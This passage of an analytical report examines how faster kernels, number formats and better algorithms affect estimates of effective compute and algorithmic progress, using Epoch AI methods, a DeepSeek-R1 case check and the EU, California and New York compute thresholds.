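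Throughput indirectly affects measured algorithmic progress because the gain from an algorithm can depend on the scale of training. According to Gundlach and colleagues, the gain over LSTMs could be as low as 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOP. If it rises steadily from there to 3,360× at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, then using 1.5 times as much compute raises it by about 16%. A kernel that lets a developer perform 1.5 times as many operations would therefore also make the same algorithm look about 16% more efficient.

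That extra gain exists only relative to an LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts models and find that their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. Their gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, so there is no progress relative to that baseline. Readers therefore need to know the reference method to interpret an annual rate of algorithmic progress.

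Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gave a much higher estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026. Ho's best guess was that the compute needed for a given capability falls by 10× a year, with an 80% chance that the rate is between 2× and 50×. This includes post-training (the stages after pretraining, such as reinforcement learning), which the 2024 study left out, and the effect of better data. Ho calls the evidence shoddy and expects the guess to change. One problem is that the earlier method assumed all developers had equally good software at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that relaxing this assumption could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine.

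Patel and Han (2026) tested the role of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models on different combinations of the two, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data was worth 12.0× and better models 3.7×. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they give about 44× in six years, or 1.9× a year. This yearly rate is far below Ho's 10×, but it excludes post-training and unpublished methods, and the models were tiny.

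However far apart they are, these estimates all measure progress in training FLOP. None of them includes the time that a better kernel saves.

### Is FlashAttention algorithmic progress?

Researchers disagree about how to classify FlashAttention, which computes the same attention in less time. Gundlach and colleagues list it among advances that reduce time and energy without changing FLOP counts, so they exclude it from FLOP efficiency. If they counted executed operations instead of required ones, FlashAttention would be a small loss in FLOP efficiency, because Dao and colleagues measured 13% more operations than in standard attention.

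Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, count FlashAttention as an algorithmic advance that helps at every scale. Their calculation of compute-equivalent gain treats compute as proportional to active parameters times training steps. FlashAttention changes neither, so they give it a formal gain of 1× and list its 2–4× speedup separately.

They also measured it by training small GPT-2-style models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, for 50,000 steps with and without FlashAttention. They checked how many steps the FlashAttention version needed to match the baseline's final loss.

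| Model | Compute-equivalent gain | Training time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters | 1.06× | 106 → 83 minutes | 1.28× |
| 110 million parameters | 1.00× | 484 → 320 minutes | 1.51× |

The 6% gain for the smaller model is most likely noise, because FlashAttention computes the same function apart from rounding and its true gain in FLOP should be 1×. The 6% corresponds to reaching the target about 3,000 steps early, and the final losses were 3.794 and 3.799. The result indicates how far off such a measurement can be.

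Sanderson and colleagues do not apply their definition consistently. For sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones, they derive a compute-equivalent gain of 4.8–7× from published timings, including a kernel's speedup of 9× in the forward pass and 6× in the backward pass. They leave FlashAttention's speedup, which is also a timing, out of FlashAttention's formal gain. In their own training runs, where they counted steps, the gain from sparse attention was 0.52× in the smaller model and 0.96× in the larger one.

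They also estimate that DeepSeek-V3 had an 11× gain over Llama 3.1 405B, by dividing the two models' chip-hours. That calculation mixes FLOP savings with differences in chips, number formats and utilization. The distortion is small here because both runs averaged about 340 trillion useful FLOP/s per chip on the 6 × N × D count, so the ratio of their FLOP, 11.6, is close to the ratio of their chip-hours. If DeepSeek's chips had run half as fast, the chip-hour method would have halved the apparent algorithmic gain.

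*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the broadest definition. It catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those that improve hardware utilization or context length as well as those that lower the loss. Among them are FlashAttention and ZeRO, which saves memory by spreading the data structures used to train a model over many chips.

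Nine of the 36 innovations in the catalogue took negligible FLOP to develop. Work on throughput differs from other research because, when a new implementation is mathematically equivalent to the old one, researchers don't have to train a large model to check whether it learns as well. A few forward and backward passes are enough, though they may need many chips. ZeRO's developers used hardware with a combined speed of 50,000 trillion FLOP/s, equivalent to about 50 H100s, but ran hardly any operations in total.

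Barnett counts innovations but does not estimate how large a gain each one produced, so the catalogue cannot provide an annual rate. For a rate, Barnett cites Ho and colleagues' figure of about 3× a year. That figure does not fully cover the gains from the 36 innovations in the catalogue, because it excludes the time savings for which some of them were listed.

| Source | Treatment of FlashAttention | Gain assigned |
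|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Mentioned as an innovation, time savings outside the estimate | none |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Outside FLOP efficiency | none |
| Sanderson and colleagues | Algorithmic advance | 1×, with a 2–4× speedup listed separately |
| Barnett | Algorithmic innovation | none |
| Patel and Han | Makes larger amounts of compute usable | none |

Any of these conventions can work. Trouble starts when someone takes a list of innovations from one source and a growth rate from another.

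### FLOP needed and hardware needed

Developers pay for chips rather than operations, so it helps to split effective compute in two ways:

**effective compute = FLOP performed × algorithmic efficiency**

**effective compute = rated capacity × hardware efficiency × algorithmic efficiency**

Algorithmic efficiency is the FLOP saving over a reference method. Rated capacity is the number of operations the chips could perform during the run at their peak speed in one fixed number format. Hardware efficiency is the share of that capacity used for required operations. It equals MFU if the run uses the fixed format and the MFU covers all the chip time. Kernels, compilers and faster formats raise hardware efficiency.

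OpenAI's GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP to train. On 10,000 V100s, each with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, this would take 14.8 days at about 20% utilization. At 50% utilization, the same run would need the same number of FLOP but 40% of the hardware. If better algorithms also cut the FLOP by a factor of 10, the hardware needed would fall by a factor of about 25. Only the factor of 10 would count in an estimate of algorithmic progress, although a developer planning a budget would care about the full factor of 25.

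The two figures can also diverge over time. Unless number formats keep shrinking, hardware efficiency has a ceiling, and the estimates of utilization across large runs put current practice fairly close to it. FLOP savings have no such ceiling, so a forecast that extends a trend in hardware needed should treat the two factors separately.

### Counting each gain once

Double counting usually happens when someone multiplies the FLOP of a real training run by "software progress" without checking what that term includes. Suppose a cluster could perform 10²⁶ FLOP at its rated peak in the time allotted for a run. At 30% utilization, it performs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

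Engineers then write kernels that make training 1.5 times as fast, which raises utilization to 45%. The next run takes just as long and performs 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Researchers have meanwhile found a method that needs half as many FLOP for the same loss. The effective compute of the second run, with the first run's method as the reference, is

**4.5 × 10²⁵ × 2 = 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP**

The second run's effective compute is 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the first run's. An analyst who multiplies the second run's 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the full 3× software improvement (1.5 × 2) gets 1.35 × 10²⁶, which is 1.5 times too high. This counts the kernel speedup twice, because the faster kernels had already raised the run's FLOP from 3 × 10²⁵ to 4.5 × 10²⁵.

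If the developer had instead used the faster kernels to finish early, the run would have stayed at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its effective compute would have been 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with the doubling due entirely to the better method. The kernels would have saved a third of the chip-hours without improving the model. The same kernels can therefore multiply effective compute by 1.5 or leave it unchanged, depending on whether the developer uses the time saved for more training.

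A single chain of factors prevents the error:

**effective compute = dollars × (chip-hours per dollar) × (rated FLOP per chip-hour) × hardware efficiency × algorithmic efficiency**

An analyst can start from any quantity in the chain, but must then multiply it by every factor to its right and none to its left.

| Starting quantity | Multiply by | Already included |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP performed | algorithmic efficiency | prices, chips, kernels, compilers, formats |
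| Chip-hours | rated speed, hardware efficiency, algorithmic efficiency | prices |
| Dollars | chip-hours per dollar and all the factors above | nothing |

In the invented example, both runs use the same cluster for the same amount of time. Someone who starts from chip-hours sees no growth, so they have to multiply by 1.5 for the kernels and by 2 for the method. Someone who starts from FLOP has already counted the 1.5× from the kernels and only has to multiply by 2 for the method. Both get a total of 3×.

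Three details can still distort the result. FLOP readings from a chip's counters include recomputation, which can inflate them by a third. Switching from BF16 to a narrower format raises hardware efficiency if the chip's rated BF16 speed remains the baseline, but any extra tokens needed to reach the same loss should lower algorithmic efficiency. The gains from different algorithmic changes often overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes they had tested, the total gain over an LSTM was 7.9×, but multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7×.

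### Gains that fit no multiplier

Some software makes previously impossible runs possible. For a sequence of 131,072 tokens, the table of attention scores for one head has about 17 billion entries and takes up 34 gigabytes in BF16. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a large model has dozens of heads in every layer. A basic implementation that stores these tables would soon run out of memory, and more time would not help. FlashAttention avoids this problem because it never stores the whole table.

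If the old method cannot train on long sequences, no amount of extra compute lets it match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain is infinite. One can also measure the gain by how much less compute the new method needs to match the old one on the short sequences the old one could handle. FlashAttention does not reduce the operations required on those sequences, so this gain is 1×. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, a short essay, points out that people often confuse these two measures, even though they can give different results.

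The choice of metric matters just as much. According to the same essay, context lengths grew slowly until about 2022, when FlashAttention appeared, and then increased dramatically, while the loss on standard tests kept falling fairly steadily. A researcher would therefore see a breakthrough in 2022 when tracking context length but not when tracking loss.

Patel and Han similarly argue that model research in general has mainly helped by making larger amounts of compute usable, rather than by saving FLOP. As models, sequences and clusters grow, gradients can explode, memory can run out and training can become impractically slow. They count FlashAttention among the innovations that reduced these problems. If they are right, their figure of 3.7× for better models understates what that research achieved, because few of these problems arise at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

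During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at once, while an LSTM has to process them one after another. Chips do thousands of multiplications in parallel, so they can do a transformer's operations faster. Sanderson and colleagues consider this the transformer's key benefit. A FLOP count doesn't measure this extra speed, so the 352× gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to the switch from LSTMs to transformers leaves it out.

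Such gains are best reported in words, or as the longest sequence and largest model a given cluster can handle in training. A multiplier for them would depend almost entirely on the test used.

### What a faster fall in loss reveals about its cause

If nobody publishes a run's FLOP or chip-hours, one might try to infer software progress from the run's results. OpenAI published such results in November 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed pretraining loss as a measure for comparing developers and setting shared safety standards, and disclosed the losses of OpenAI's own models.

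*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses losses from 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Two straight lines fitted to the released models show the loss falling by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast, after a break in February 2026.

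More chips, longer runs, faster kernels, methods that need fewer FLOP and better data can all lower pretraining loss. If the test is fair, its results are good evidence that OpenAI's effective pretraining compute has jumped, but they cannot show which of these causes produced the jump.

#### How much could faster code explain?

A rough calculation can at least put limits on the role of throughput. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the losses: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. The calculation assumes that the part of the loss above some floor is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.093, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured on web text. Under that assumption, the table shows how much effective compute it would take to lower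 the loss from 0.91 to 0.76, and how far below 0.91 a 1.5× throughput gain would bring it if the developer used the gain to perform more operations.

| Assumed floor | Effective compute needed | Fall from 1.5× throughput | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7× | 0.034 | 22% |
| 0.3 | 21× | 0.023 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 134× | 0.015 | 10% |

Nobody outside OpenAI knows the loss floor for this test text, and the exponent for code may be quite different. The compute needed varies almost 20-fold across the table, so the loss alone is a poor basis for estimating effective compute. But in every row, a 1.5× kernel gain accounts for less than a quarter of the fall. Since a run at 40% MFU can gain at most 2.5× without changing format, faster code was probably not the main cause.

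#### Problems with the timing

The sharp bend in February 2026 could reflect gains that had built up over several years, rather than OpenAI's efficiency suddenly improving seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post about the data on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training. If the company then put several years of better chips, kernels and methods into a larger base model, the gains would all appear within a few months of releases.

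GPT-4.5 supports this reading. It was larger than other models of its time, and its loss was close to that of the much later GPT-5.5. A developer's choice of model size can evidently move the curve as much as a year of research.

The test may exaggerate the bend. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the graph does not correct for this. If the newer tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, which would raise the later models' loss and make progress before 2026 look slower than it was. OpenAI also concedes that the held-out text is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement, though the blog's author doubts it. Training on more code would lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase more than it improved the model elsewhere.

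OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing the training FLOP, chip-hours and chip types for each model. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 reached similar losses, so the ratio of their training FLOP would be a direct estimate of the FLOP saving between them, including the saving from better data. Researchers could then use the chip-hours and chip types to work out how much faster the hardware and code had become.

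#### What happens after pretraining

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards good answers. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3. The two models had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A model generates a lot of text in that stage, so kernels that speed up generation let a developer fit in more practice. This may make the model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

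### Effective compute in safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will test and restrict their models. These frameworks could use effective compute as a trigger, for example by requiring new tests whenever it has grown by a set factor. The trigger would work only if the framework stated a starting quantity and a reference method. In the invented example above, where effective compute grew 3×, a developer that counted its kernels twice would report 4.5× and run its tests too early, while one that started from chip-hours and left out the kernels would report 2× and run them too late.

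The main published figure of this kind falls well short of that standard. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework, has included an estimate that post-training improves efficiency by 3× a year. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic called this an "informal estimate" and gave no reasoning. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the 3× includes faster generation during reinforcement learning or only better methods.

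Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. A loss limit applies whether a developer reaches it with more chips, better data or faster kernels, so nobody has to measure each one's contribution separately.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded by publishing the company's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica's summary of the response, developers whose pretraining was limited would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better ways to train. Faster kernels would help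 with both, since they speed up reinforcement learning and experiments.

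## Estimating the compute of an undisclosed training run

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B for outsiders to calculate its training compute and check the result against its chip-hours. Many leading developers publish far less, so outsiders have to estimate their models' training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database of AI models, describes three methods: counting operations, multiplying chip time by an assumed utilization, and inferring compute from benchmark scores.

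### Counting operations

For a language model, the training compute in FLOP is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens, with repeated tokens counted each time. For other architectures, the estimator adds up the operations in each layer. Epoch AI's example is the original 2017 transformer, whose forward pass took about 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token. Tripling this to include the backward pass and multiplying by 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens gives 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

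Faster kernels and better compilers cannot bias this estimate, because it does not depend on how long the run took. Number formats hardly affect it either. Epoch AI applies no multiplier for precision, so a 4-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one, and any extra tokens that a narrow format requires are already counted in D, the number of training tokens. The formula's main omission is attention, which added only 9% to the compute for Llama 3.1 405B and 14% for DeepSeek-V3.

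Epoch AI therefore prefers this method, but it requires the number of parameters and tokens, which developers of closed models rarely disclose. Estimators must also decide which compute to count. Epoch AI's totals include the compute of any pretrained model that the developer built on, and its database lists fine-tuning separately. How to count synthetic data is less settled. If a large model writes training text for a smaller one, the smaller model's total could arguably include the compute used to train the larger one, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) points out.

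### Multiplying chips, time and utilization

If the hardware is better known than the model, an outsider can calculate

**FLOP = n × t × P × u**

where n chips run for t seconds, each with a peak throughput of P, and u is the utilization. OpenAI said, for example, that its 2020 image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, with a peak of 125 trillion FLOP/s, and 30% utilization, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both assumptions are about software. For the medical model MedBERT, whose developers did not report the precision, Epoch AI puts the uncertainty from that omission at a factor of 4.

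Epoch AI considers 30–50% utilization typical for large distributed runs. When a developer doesn't report utilization, Epoch AI uses a figure from comparable models of the same period. Few such figures are available, since only 22 models in its study of compute growth had a utilization figure.

The default may also be too high for recent models. Beam and EngGPT2, both from 2026, averaged about 20% of their chips' 16-bit peak. In the Epoch AI article *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed 15–35% for pretraining by the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. They went below the default because the H800 has slower memory and links than the H100.

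Even a chip's peak throughput can be uncertain. In early 2025, Epoch AI calculated an MFU of 23% for DeepSeek-V3, assuming a version of the H800 that peaks at 1,500 trillion FLOP/s in FP8. Using the usual peak of 1,979 trillion gives 17%.

The best-known estimate of this kind is for GPT-4. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. At 30–50% utilization in 16-bit precision, that is 1.8–3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP corresponds to about 33% utilization.

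Unless the length of the run has leaked, it has to be guessed too. Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020, so an estimate based on a two-year-old run could be about half the actual length. Some estimates start from the cost of training instead. Anthropic suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI used that figure to estimate its training compute at 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The range is wide because anyone who knows only the budget still has to guess the hourly price of a chip and how well the developer used it.

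#### 100,000 H100s for 90 days

Suppose satellite images and press reports establish that a developer used 100,000 H100s for 90 days. At their rated peak, the chips could have performed 7.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16 or 1.54 × 10²⁷ in FP8.

| Format | Utilization | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 30% of BF16 peak | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |
| BF16 | 50% of BF16 peak | 3.8 × 10²⁶ |
| FP8 | 20% of FP8 peak | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
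| FP8 | 40% of FP8 peak | 6.2 × 10²⁶ |

The highest result is 2.7 times the lowest, even though the number of chips and the time are known exactly. For scale, the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary of key findings is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The top of the range looks unlikely for a run on this chip. DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 reached 17–20% of the FP8 peak, which would put the example at 2.6–3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, inside the BF16 range. NVIDIA's tuned software for DeepSeek-V3 reached 33% on the newer GB300, and a run that matched it would come to 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Replacing the BF16 peak with the FP8 peak while still assuming 40% utilization doubles the estimate, but disclosed runs give little support for that assumption.

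The choice of format will matter more as FP8 spreads. Earlier formats became the default within five years, so Epoch AI expects that FP8 could be standard by around 2028.

The bottom of the range may be too high, because the 90 days are calendar time, while many published utilization figures cover only the time when training steps were running. Counting interruptions and other uses of the cluster, Beam delivered about 14% of its peak. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would perform 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and the top of the range would be almost 6 times the bottom.

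### Chip time that is not pretraining

Developers also use their chips for work that never ends up in a released model. Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, 22.6% of MiniMax's and 12.3% of Z.ai's. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. Counting all of OpenAI's spending on this compute as training would therefore overestimate the cost of its released models about tenfold.

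These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Denain and Wu note that experiments usually run at lower utilization than final runs, because chips sit idle during debugging, after failed jobs and between runs. Final runs therefore probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending.

#### Reinforcement learning

Time spent on reinforcement learning is harder to separate because it does contribute to the released model. In each round, the model generates answers to a batch of questions, a stage called the rollout. A program or another model then scores the answers, and the software updates the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

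Rollouts make poor use of a chip's arithmetic units. The model generates each answer one token at a time, so each time a parameter is loaded from memory, it is used for only one token per answer in progress. An H100 would need about 300 answers in progress to keep its arithmetic units busy, and it also has to read stored attention data for each of them. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed. Answers also vary in length, so chips that finish early often wait for those generating the longest answers.

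*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) collects measurements of how much of each training step goes to rollouts. Earlier work found roughly 70%, 85% and, for long answers, over 90%. The paper's own tests gave 49% with ordinary answers and 58% with long chains of reasoning. The share depends on the workload, and developers of closed models don't disclose theirs.

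*Olmo 3* (2025), which documents a family of open models, describes a set-up that generates answers and updates the model on separate chips. For the 32-billion-parameter model, 20 H100 machines generated answers and 8 did the updates, but those 8 spent 75% of their time waiting for answers. *Olmo 3* puts the compute for generation at about 5 times that for updates. However, 8 machines that are busy a quarter of the time are equivalent to 2 fully busy ones, which gives a ratio of 10. The same calculation for the 7-billion-parameter model gives 14, which matches the published figure.

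There is little agreement on what utilization to assume. Denain and Wu give 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the main text of their article and 1–10% in its appendix. The geometric midpoints are 10% and 3%, so choosing one range over the other changes the estimated FLOP of this stage threefold. Any figure could also go out of date quickly. Gholipour and colleagues compare 80 methods for making rollouts more efficient, some of which speed up generation while others reduce the number of answers needed.

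Here is how the example changes if the 90 days include all these activities. The shares of chip time are invented.

| Activity | Share of chip time | Utilization (BF16) | FLOP towards the final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 60% | 40% | 1.85 × 10²⁶ |
| Reinforcement learning | 25% | 5% | 0.10 × 10²⁶ |
| Failed runs and experiments | 15% | – | 0 |
| Total | 100% | – | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

Applying 40% to the whole 90 days would give 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 1.6 times the correct figure. Reinforcement learning takes a quarter of the chip time here but contributes only 5% of the FLOP.

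### DeepSeek-R1: an estimate checked against a disclosure

DeepSeek made R1 by training DeepSeek-V3 further, mainly with reinforcement learning, and at first did not say what this had cost. Epoch AI estimated the compute used in the first phase, which produced a model called R1-Zero, by counting operations. It read the number of steps and the average answer length from graphs in DeepSeek's paper. The paper did not state how many questions each step used or how many answers the model wrote to each question, so Epoch AI took both numbers from DeepSeek's earlier work and called them the biggest source of uncertainty.

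The count came to 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, using 8 FLOP per active parameter per token to allow for the compute used by attention during generation. At the same utilization as in pretraining, this would have cost about $1 million. Epoch AI judged utilization as low as 5% to be unrealistic.

Later that year, DeepSeek published R1's training cost in *Nature*, the first such figure it had released, as CTV News reported. The expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the missing numbers.

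| | Epoch AI's estimate | DeepSeek's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Questions per step | 1,024 | 32 |
| Answers per question | 64 | 16 |
| Total answers | 524 million | 5.3 million |
| Cost of R1-Zero | about $1 million | $202,000 |

The model wrote about 100 times fewer answers than Epoch AI assumed, but the training cost only about 5 times less, so utilization must have been about 20 times lower than in pretraining. With the same average of 4,000 tokens per answer and the same 8 FLOP, the disclosed run needed 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. DeepSeek used 101,000 H800-hours, enough for 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP at the BF16 peak, so utilization was a little under 2%. Answers became much longer late in the run, but even if they averaged 8,000 tokens, utilization would have been about 4%.

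Waiting for long answers probably explains much of this. Each rollout produced 8,192 answers, enough for 16 training steps, so the run had 650 rollouts. The run took 198 hours, or about 18 minutes per rollout including the updates. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek served R1 to users at around 50 tokens per second. At that speed, an average answer takes 80 seconds. An answer of the maximum length takes 11 minutes under the 32,768-token limit that applied for most of the run, and 22 minutes under the later limit of 65,536. If at least one answer in every rollout reached the limit, waiting for the longest answers would account for about 143 of the 198 hours.

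The hardware method would also have failed here. Applying 30–50% utilization to the disclosed chip-hours gives 1.1–1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, 17 to 29 times the number calculated from the answers. This error would matter a great deal for a model whose training used half its chip time on reinforcement learning, but it hardly changes R1's total, since R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 4% as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining and 0.2% as many FLOP.

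Developers have been putting more compute into reinforcement learning. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that it took 1–30% as much compute as the base model. Epoch AI's article on GPT-5 cites an estimate that reinforcement learning compute could grow tenfold every four months, though Epoch AI expected that pace to last little more than a year.

Counting operations can underestimate the compute used for reinforcement learning, because developers may discard many of the answers their models write. *Olmo 3* describes an earlier sampling method that generated answers to three times as many questions as each training batch used. An outsider who knew only the size of the training batches would miss two-thirds of the generated answers.

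### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

If neither the model nor the hardware is known, the remaining evidence is the model's performance. Epoch AI collects benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known and fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses each curve to find the compute that corresponds to the undisclosed model's score, and takes the median of these estimates.

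Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the remaining models. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. For Qwen-2, the estimate was 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the true 3.0 × 10²⁴. For DeepSeek-V2, it was too high by a factor of 4.6, probably because the model's architecture let it perform better for the same compute than most of the models used to fit the curves.

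Compute estimates based on benchmark scores are generally too high for models trained more efficiently than the reference models. A benchmark score reflects effective compute, so a method that needs fewer FLOP, or better training data, raises it just as a larger run would. If efficiency improves by 2.7× a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model released a year after the reference models will appear to have used 2.7 times its real compute. Epoch AI tries to limit this bias by fitting the curves only to models at least as compute-efficient as the Llama 3 family. It did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, because that model came out later than the others and the result would probably have been too high.

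Faster kernels do not cause the same error. They raise a model's scores only if the developer uses them to perform more operations, which also raises the actual compute.

Scores track compute even less closely for reasoning models, and Epoch AI does not use the method for them. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new training techniques let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks but very likely used less training compute, so an estimate based on those tasks would rank the two in the wrong order.

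The method can also give results that are too low. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 from benchmarks. Its separate analysis of OpenAI's spending, based partly on satellite images of the data centre, estimated that the model was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Training in BF16 would then have taken between 9.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for the smallest cluster and shortest time at 30% utilization, and 7.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for the largest and longest at 50%. Utilization would have to be about 10% to match the benchmark estimate with a cluster size and training time in the middle of their ranges. Either the cluster did a lot of other work in those months, or GPT-4.5 scored worse than its compute would predict. The second explanation is plausible because the curves flatten near the top of a benchmark, where a small difference in score corresponds to a large difference in compute.

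### How to state an estimate

Epoch AI grades its compute estimates by their 90% intervals. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. In its documentation, Epoch allows a "Confident" grade for estimates that assume 30–50% utilization, which is reasonable if the chips, the number format and the time spent on pretraining are known. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example of a speculative estimate, because both the hardware and the duration come from second-hand reports.

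A grade does not tell readers which fact would change the number. A more useful statement gives the range, the method, the number format with its peak, and the assumption whose plausible alternatives move the result most. For the 100,000-chip example, it could read:

We estimate that the training run used about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with a plausible range of 1–6 × 10²⁶. We calculated this from 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 33% of their dense BF16 peak, averaged over all chip time. The estimate depends most on the number format. If the run used FP8 at 33% of the FP8 peak, the result would be 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

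Epoch AI's FLOP estimate for R1 was about 100 times too high, but Epoch included the formula and identified the two doubtful inputs. Once DeepSeek published the real values, anyone could correct the estimate by changing a few numbers.

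## What faster software does to compute thresholds

The European Union, California and New York place extra duties on developers when a model's training exceeds a fixed number of operations, so an error of a factor of 2 in a compute estimate can put a model on the wrong side of a threshold. A faster kernel makes a threshold cheaper and quicker to reach without changing how many operations a given model needs. Some software choices do affect that number.

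### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Their providers have to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". Under Article 51, any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having them, though its provider can contest the classification.

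The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, which Parliament approved in June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, keeps the threshold at 10²⁵. Enforcement began on 2 August. The EU's AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

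California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Most duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

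### Which operations count in the EU

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains how to calculate a model's cumulative training compute. The general rule is to include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission also settles several cases the rule leaves open.

| Compute spent on | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and any other updates of the parameters | yes |
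| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including discarded data | yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters went into the new one | yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | no |
| Training a larger model that the new one learns to imitate (distillation) | no |
| Training reward models, which score answers in reinforcement learning | no |
| Evaluations, exploratory research and failed data experiments | no |
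| Recomputation to save memory | no |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used for all 100 samples counts toward the threshold. The same presumably applies to reinforcement learning, where developers may discard many of the answers their models write.

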